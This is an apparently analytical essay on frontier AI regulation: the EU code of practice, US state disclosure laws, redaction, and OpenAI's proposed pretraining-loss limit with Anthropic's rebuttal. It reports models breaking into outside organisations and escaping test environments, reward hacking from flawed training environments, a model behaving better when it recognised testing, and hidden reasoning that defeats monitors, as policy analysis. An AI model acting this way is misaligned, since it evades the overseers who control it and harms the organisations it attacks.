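The code reduces several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The developer chooses a reference model that either was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or has been through the full risk process. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and on tests for the risk in question, apart from small increases that add no real danger. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm.

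If the reference model scores 60 on a general test and 40 on a biology test, a new model scoring 58 and 40 could qualify, but one scoring 58 and 47 probably could not, even though its general score is also below the reference model's. A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, its developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

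This helps companies with older models most. The code assumes that a developer knows its own models well enough to use them as references. To use another company's model, the developer needs everything that a full risk assessment would require, including the weights. OpenAI can compare a new model with one of its own, but a start-up can't compare its model with OpenAI's hosted products. A well-documented open-weight model may be the only reference available to a newcomer, so companies that publish weights can make compliance easier for others. They will find it harder to use their own hosted models as references. If a developer has offered a model safely through an API and wants to publish the weights of an equally capable one, the two models' scores will match, but their safeguards and the ways they can be misused will differ.

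The other allowances are for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps". They can put less detail in their reports and ask the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, for help with outside evaluation. They also get simpler rules on responsibility for risk. By default, a signatory can meet those rules with a board committee that oversees risk, senior managers responsible for it, an executive outside research and product development who monitors it, and an internal audit function. A small company can assign oversight to one board member and monitoring to one manager. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a checklist for dividing up these jobs and found that this part of the commitment needed the most clarification.

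None of these allowances lowers the technical requirements. The experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter. Soder and Prović report that the Act's compute trigger already covered about 33 models when the code appeared. Heidrich thought that start-ups might find the requirements impossible to meet. This is more plausible for a start-up whose first model is at the frontier, because it has no suitable reference model and needs the full process straight away. It overstates the difficulty for a company whose model resembles an older one it can examine.

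### Who signed, who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, saying that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach.

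Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, both major publishers of open weights, are not on the list of signatories either, though we can't tell why from the list alone.

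Most of the signatures are little guide to how developers view the safety chapter, since it applies only to companies with a systemic-risk model. Heidrich named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral as the developers it was likely to cover. Five of those six accepted the chapter. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, Google publishes Gemma, and OpenAI released gpt-oss within weeks of announcing that it would sign. So publishing weights did not stop a company from signing, and Kaplan's stated objections were about legal scope, not weights.

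Company strategy explains the split better than distribution method does, but six companies are a small sample, and the most prominent open-weight publishers of 2025 did not sign. Meta could also afford to refuse because it has the lawyers to design and defend its own way of complying. A smaller publisher with the same objections might have signed to avoid that expense.

### Enforcement since August 2026

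Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that it can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 million in turnover could in theory lose half of it, while one with €30 billion could lose no more than 3 per cent, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

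The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

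*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the first requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. This may have been an efficient use of staff, but it let companies with established relationships in Brussels answer in conversation while others had to reply to legal letters. OpenAI and Anthropic were among those in close contact, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a model from each. The next day a Commission spokesman said, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

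Despite this close contact, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests in October about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the doubt is over whether the law covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The code is clearer, since signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release.

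In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to use its stronger powers and to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

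By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fine, restriction or recall under these rules. The incidents it is investigating involve models that the developers ran themselves, so it has not yet had to decide in public what a developer that publishes its weights should do about a dangerous copy of its model.

### Whose practices become the norm?

Supporters of process rules value the freedom they leave developers. The sulphur standard of 1979 pushed power companies towards one device, but a signatory of the code can argue for filtered training data, filters on a hosted service, a gradual release or something new. The chapter recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

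Critics can reply that the code makes the largest laboratories' existing practices mandatory for everyone. Soder and Prović observe that its framework duty mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a late draft, measure by measure, with leading companies' public documents and collects the matching passages.

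The code's definitions make this a continuing process. "Best practice" means whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, and "state of the art" means work that goes beyond it. Signatories will often have to match the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the richest laboratories start using more expensive evaluations, smaller developers may have to follow or defend a cheaper method. They would then be in much the same position as a reactor designer who asks the NRC for exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants.

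Independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people from industry, universities, governments and civil society took part, so the large laboratories did not simply write the rules for themselves. The rules are also stricter than the companies' voluntary policies. They set fixed deadlines and require companies to define risk levels in advance. A practice may also have spread among large laboratories because it works.

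For a small API provider, the main problem is cost, which simpler reports and shared evaluation could reduce. Publishers of open weights face a harder problem. The drafters adapted the security and access duties to published weights, but being free to choose a safeguard does little to help the publisher of a dangerous model if no available safeguard still works after fine-tuning.

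## Who bears the cost of disclosure rules?

A developer that publishes its weights can comply with a disclosure rule even without safeguards that survive fine-tuning, because it only has to report truthfully what it did. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Reporting still burdens developers, and how much depends on what they must reveal, who reads it, and what readers can do with it.

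### What developers disclose, and to whom

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most duties, and all three impose the heaviest only on large developers with models above 10^26 FLOP. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws as a set that looks deliberately coordinated.

| Duty | California (since January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027) |
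|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Publish, with the same contents | Publish, from January 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Publish | Publish, with the same contents | Publish |
| Incident report | Tell the state within 15 days | Tell the state within 72 hours | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

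The framework explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover governance, cybersecurity and the risks of models the company uses only internally.

According to ZwillGen, a law firm, every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model with basic facts such as its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical report that many laboratories already publish with a new model, can serve as this report.

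Other information goes only to officials. Developers send catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). The state exempts the incident reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

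New York adds a registration duty. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state. It must also pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The public will also be able to report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

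The Illinois audit is the largest addition. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. New York's legislature had passed a similar duty, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying. The Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Qualified auditors may be scarce by then, since California's registry of certified AI auditors need not be fully running until 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

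The EU's documentation rules apply to much smaller companies too, because they have no revenue test. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation covering the model's design, training methods and compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. It must also publish a summary of its training data, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. In the summary, the provider names the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and discloses whether it used customers' data or synthetic data, but it doesn't have to list individual works. Open-weight developers that use a free licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, but they must still publish the summary.

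### Writing it down and giving secrets away

Writing a framework costs least for companies that already had one, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, one company has released a single framework designed to fit all three state laws, so the second and third laws require little extra drafting.

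A company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold pays the most relative to its size. If the framework, the model reports and an audit cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of its revenue, too little to drive it out of business. The paperwork is a heavier burden for a European start-up with 20 staff, because it has to produce the training-data summary whatever its income.

Disclosure rules put more of an API provider's trade secrets at risk. A developer that publishes its weights has already revealed its model's size and internal design, while an API provider can keep both from its rivals. Training data and methods are valuable secrets for both kinds of developer. A start-up with one good technique may lose its whole advantage if a document reveals it, whereas an incumbent has other techniques, more chips and existing customers.

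Some of what a company loses through disclosure benefits safety. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult (Cotra 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). If a company keeps its monitoring method secret, other developers can't copy it.

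### Lawsuits and broken promises

A company's disclosure can become evidence against it. A news site owner who finds their domain in a training-data summary has a reason to consider suing, and settlements can be large. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Open weights make a copyright claim easier to investigate because the claimant can search the model for memorised passages for as long as they like. An API provider can filter out such passages, although a court may order it to produce its logs. It is therefore easiest to build a factual case against publishers of weights trained on unlicensed material, though the largest companies are the most attractive to sue.

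Risk assessments carry a similar danger. If a developer reports that its model could help someone build a weapon, the report is also evidence that the developer knew of the risk. New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue under it, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, but a victim who sued for ordinary negligence could still quote the report. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise a company to investigate less or to report its findings only in general terms.

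SB 53 binds large developers to their own published frameworks, so a specific commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards at that level and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous. A framework that promised only "appropriate" measures would have given the group little basis for its accusation.

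API providers make more promises than publishers of model weights, because they commit to monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse for as long as they offer a model. Publishers mostly make commitments that end at release, and they should be wary of promising anything about copies they don't control.

### Open weights are not open records

Disclosure may suit developers who publish their weights, since they seem to have less to hide. The best evidence on this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores one leading model from each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the company discloses the model's size or the sources of its data.

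| Weights of the scored model | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Open | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 |
| Closed | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 |

The open group leads overall, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that it also leads in every broad area of the index. But IBM accounts for most of the gap. Without IBM, the open average drops to 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known publishers of weights in the group, average 30, which is lower than the closed developers' average. Mistral publishes many models but counts as closed because the researchers scored one that it keeps private.

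Willingness to take part also affects the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers wrote reports for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies that took part averaged 54 and the rest averaged 25, a wider gap than the one between open and closed companies. A company that already values transparency is more likely to submit a report, so the scores probably reflect company policy more than the choice to publish weights.

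Anyone who downloads a model's weights can learn things that many closed developers conceal. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, which anyone with the weights can read directly. Outsiders can also run their own safety tests, study the model's internal workings and see how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals, all without needing the developer's cooperation or having to trust its account.

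But weights contain no record of which data the developer used, how much compute it spent on failed experiments, or what its staff found in tests before release. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta let people download Llama 4 but published no technical report for it.

After release, an API provider can report how many accounts it closed for attempted misuse, which requests its filters blocked and what people use the model for. A publisher knows this only for copies it hosts. But API providers rarely publish this information. The Index researchers name four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, the use of models and the effects of that use on society. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private channels instead of to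 the public.

The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the duty to answer them. A law that demanded usage statistics would require publishers of weights to report data they cannot feasibly collect. API providers would have to reveal secrets if the law instead demanded the model's size and design, which would place no burden on publishers of weights.

### Who gains from the power to redact

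SB 53 lets a developer remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The developer initially decides what to remove, and readers can't judge whether a deletion was necessary without seeing the deleted text.

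METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a company may want to remove from a report. The evaluators interviewed staff and saw internal figures on training, compute and unreleased models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was contributing to the research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

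This was a voluntary arrangement, not a filing under SB 53. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so the public could tell whether the conclusion relied on evidence they could not see.

Other reviews suggest that Anthropic removed material more because of its commercial value than to avoid embarrassment. In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models would act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was lighter and drew on less secret material, so the comparison is imperfect. But Anthropic also let METR publish an unwelcome finding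 in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold when it reported in August.

A company can also withhold information without redacting anything, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's earlier report, in February, had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that it relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

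Companies also choose when to disclose information they have kept secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gave compute and training information as examples of what the company could not share publicly. Seven weeks later, an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the company's models that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, to support its case for a lower threshold. The disclosure was useful to legislators, but it came at a time that suited Anthropic.

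The power to redact helps API providers at the frontier most, because they have valuable secrets that outsiders have no other way to learn. If a developer that publishes its weights removed a biology score from its report, another laboratory could download the model and repeat the test. Incumbents also benefit because they can attract evaluators to vouch for hidden evidence. Anthropic, for example, has given a METR team access like that of its own employees. A little-known start-up that redacted the same material would have to ask readers to trust its account.

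Regulators could reduce this advantage by reading the full documents in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but thinks Congress should demand the complete version. Confidential access would protect trade secrets from rivals without letting companies make the final decision about what matters. It wouldn't help outside scientists, who Cotra argues should be able to examine the evidence and form their own views.

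### SB 53's first year

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and its supporters justify it mainly by the information it will produce. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. That checking is still weak. The report urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It also treats basic matters as undecided, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its writers know the subject from several sides, since one has moved to the state office that receives those reports and another to Anthropic.

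The law's largest test so far came in the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Besides the doubt about compute, the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside both. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. Detailed public accounts of the incident came from investigations that were not conducted under the law, including one by METR.

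Readers can use the published frameworks to check that a company has a policy on a given risk, but they can seldom tell whether it is stricter than a rival's, because each developer defines its own danger levels. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic used a doubling in the pace of progress as its yardstick in its August report. OpenAI's 2025 policy sets its High level at a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Nobody can convert one measure into the other, so readers can't tell which company would act first. Cotra makes the broader complaint that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove.

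By contrast, the EU's code of practice includes a standard form for model documentation, on which every signatory answers the same questions about size, data, compute and energy use. This would make models easy to compare, but the completed forms aren't published. They go to regulators on request and, in part, to business customers. Only the training-data summary is both standardised and public.

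## Can a standard change how models are trained and built?

A rule that limits a measured quantity can change how developers train and build a model, because they then gain by improving it in ways that don't count towards the limit. Disclosure rules mostly affect what companies write about their models.

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to spend on improving a model. Every $10 million of pretraining adds 3 points to the model's score on a broad test of ability, and every $10 million of reinforcement learning adds 2. The laboratory spends everything on pretraining and gains 30 points. If a regulator then caps pretraining at $40 million, the laboratory moves the other $60 million to reinforcement learning and gains 24 points. The cap cuts spending on pretraining by 60 per cent but progress by only 20 per cent. In practice, each method yields less as a laboratory spends more on it, so most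 laboratories already use both. A cap slightly below their planned spending on pretraining would therefore reduce their progress by almost nothing.

A developer can also lower its model's measured capability without changing what the model can do. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* quotes the usual warning: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Power companies that bought scrubbers to meet the sulphur standard at least changed their plants, but a developer that only lowers its model's score has not made the model safer.

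Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that new AI laws largely assumed that models would become more capable through bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning. He was right that companies were changing their methods, but he also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 contradict that suggestion.

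### Loss and perplexity

Those figures are for pretraining loss, the quantity that OpenAI wants laboratories to limit. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token.

Take the snippet of code "for i in range". After "for", a model gives "i" a probability of 0.5, then gives "in" 0.8 and "range" 0.25:

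loss = (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39) / 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^loss ≈ 2.15

The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is calculated directly from loss, so limiting one also limits the other.

The result also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. If another company's system treated "in range" as a single token, an equally good model would give it a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The average would then cover two tokens instead of three, and the loss would be 1.15. A regulator could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but would still have to test every model on the same text.

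### The limit that OpenAI proposed

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own source code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for Astra.

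Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, after which the next limit would apply. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

He expects models with a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 to have new abilities that change the field, though he doesn't know which. If laboratories set the first limit at 0.70, OpenAI's unreleased model would be 0.032 above it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate OpenAI would reach the limit in about two and a half months, rather than the almost year and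 a half it would have taken at the earlier rate. It would then have to stop improving its base models (the models that pretraining produces), but it could continue to train them with reinforcement learning.

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute, because a developer could not stay within it by training more efficiently. It would treat a sparse model and a dense one with the same loss alike, however many operations each took to train. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers loss to compute for this reason. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural metric for limits.

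Pachocki also argues that loss sums up many abilities in one number, that models don't max it out as they do ordinary benchmarks, and that it can give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. He wrote that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

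He also concedes weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low loss can go. On OpenAI's code, the step from a loss of 0.761 to 0.732 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.65, but about 6 per cent if it were 0.30. Evenly spaced loss limits agreed by laboratories could therefore correspond to very uneven steps in ability.

### Kaplan's figures

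Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He considers it a much better guide to ability than total training compute and would keep it as an early warning, but he objects to using it alone as the basis for a limit.

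He compared OpenAI's loss figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

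A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference, because OpenAI measures loss before that stage of training. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

The index is Anthropic's, and the company tests its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as they are available to the public. This difference could distort comparisons between the two companies, but it matters much less when comparing OpenAI's models with each other. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss does not capture gains from reasoning, and he proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan's figures are therefore strongest as evidence against a limit based on loss alone.

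### How to make a model look worse

Kaplan next objects that a developer could raise its measured loss with almost no downside. It could, for example, change how quickly the model learns at the end of pretraining, or use test text whose format differs from that of the training data. Neither change has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. But a company could look weaker on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

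*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability.

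It may be unclear whether a developer made a change to escape a loss limit. Developers can train a model to predict several tokens at once, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Such models may have a poor loss, or one that nobody can compare with an ordinary model's. A developer might choose such a design for good engineering reasons and escape the limit by accident. Once it knew this, it would have another reason to choose that design. A loss limit could therefore influence how developers build models as well as how they train them.

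### Would more reinforcement learning be riskier?

Kaplan also predicts that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards small, cheap base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. They might move some ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also worries laboratories would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

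He thinks this shift could make models less safe. An environment is a set of scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If its scoring is flawed, training rewards the model for exploiting the flaw, and the habit can spread to other behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

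Kaplan's main evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The misbehaviour score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He argues that stronger base models learn more general lessons from safety training.

This is weak support for his prediction, and Kaplan himself calls it preliminary. Fable was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. More importantly, the audit compared larger base models with smaller ones. It did not compare equally capable models that relied more on pretraining with ones that relied more on reinforcement learning, which is the choice a loss limit would create. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from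 OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that discussion of how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

Leaving pretraining unrestricted also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. On balance, he thinks limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning would be more dangerous.

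Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that unused training methods could build up, and that a rival could steal them or a laboratory that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. They support the limit anyway because they expect it to slow progress for a time and establish a standard that laboratories could extend.

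Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to get round all of these than loss alone. But these measures bring back some of the problems Pachocki wanted to avoid, because benchmarks go out of date and some results would come only after the laboratory had built the model.

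### Whom a loss limit would favour

A common limit would first stop whichever laboratory had the best base model. Laboratories behind it could catch up in pretraining until they reached the same limit, and those good at reinforcement learning could keep improving after that. The published figures can't be used to work out which laboratory would be stopped first, because each company used its own test data. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

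OpenAI has made progress without better base models before. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up quickly in 2026. On that account, OpenAI knows that it could still make progress under a limit on loss. But its pretraining is now improving quickly, so a limit would hold it back more than it would have a year ago. Pachocki also acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

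Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress on a public capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason to resist a limit on pretraining in 2024 than it has now.

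Anthropic's stake in Kaplan's alternative is easier to see. Its best unreleased model scores 186.3 on the index, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so on the published figures a limit on the ability of finished models would stop Anthropic first. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, for which Kaplan had no score, but it still counts against the idea that he chose his measures to hold back a rival.

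Developers who distil from other companies' models would gain from a loss limit. They usually train a finished base model on a stronger model's answers, which can make it much more capable without changing the loss measured before that stage. A compute threshold misses this gain too. The advantage is bounded, though, because the base model learns less if the limit also slows the stronger model's progress.

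If a developer publishes the weights of a base model, the limit would be easy to check, because anyone with the weights can measure the model's loss on any text. The measurement is less informative if the developer publishes only the finished model, because training after pretraining changes the probabilities the model gives to each token. The limit would also be hard to maintain for open weights, since a publisher that stopped just short of it could not prevent a well-funded user from continuing the pretraining past it.

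### Rules that depend on readable reasoning

A standard based on Pachocki's example of a milestone could require developers to show that they can catch misbehaviour by monitoring a model's written reasoning. For example, a regulator might plant 100 cases of misbehaviour and require the monitor to catch 90 of them. A model that reasons in text might pass, but one that reasons in hidden numerical states would fail even if it were safe, because the monitor would have almost nothing to read.

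Developers may want hidden reasoning because each token of text carries little information. Choosing one token out of about 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits, although much of that capacity may be unused. A model that passed such states from one step to the next might need fewer steps, or might keep several possibilities open instead of having to put them into words one at a time.

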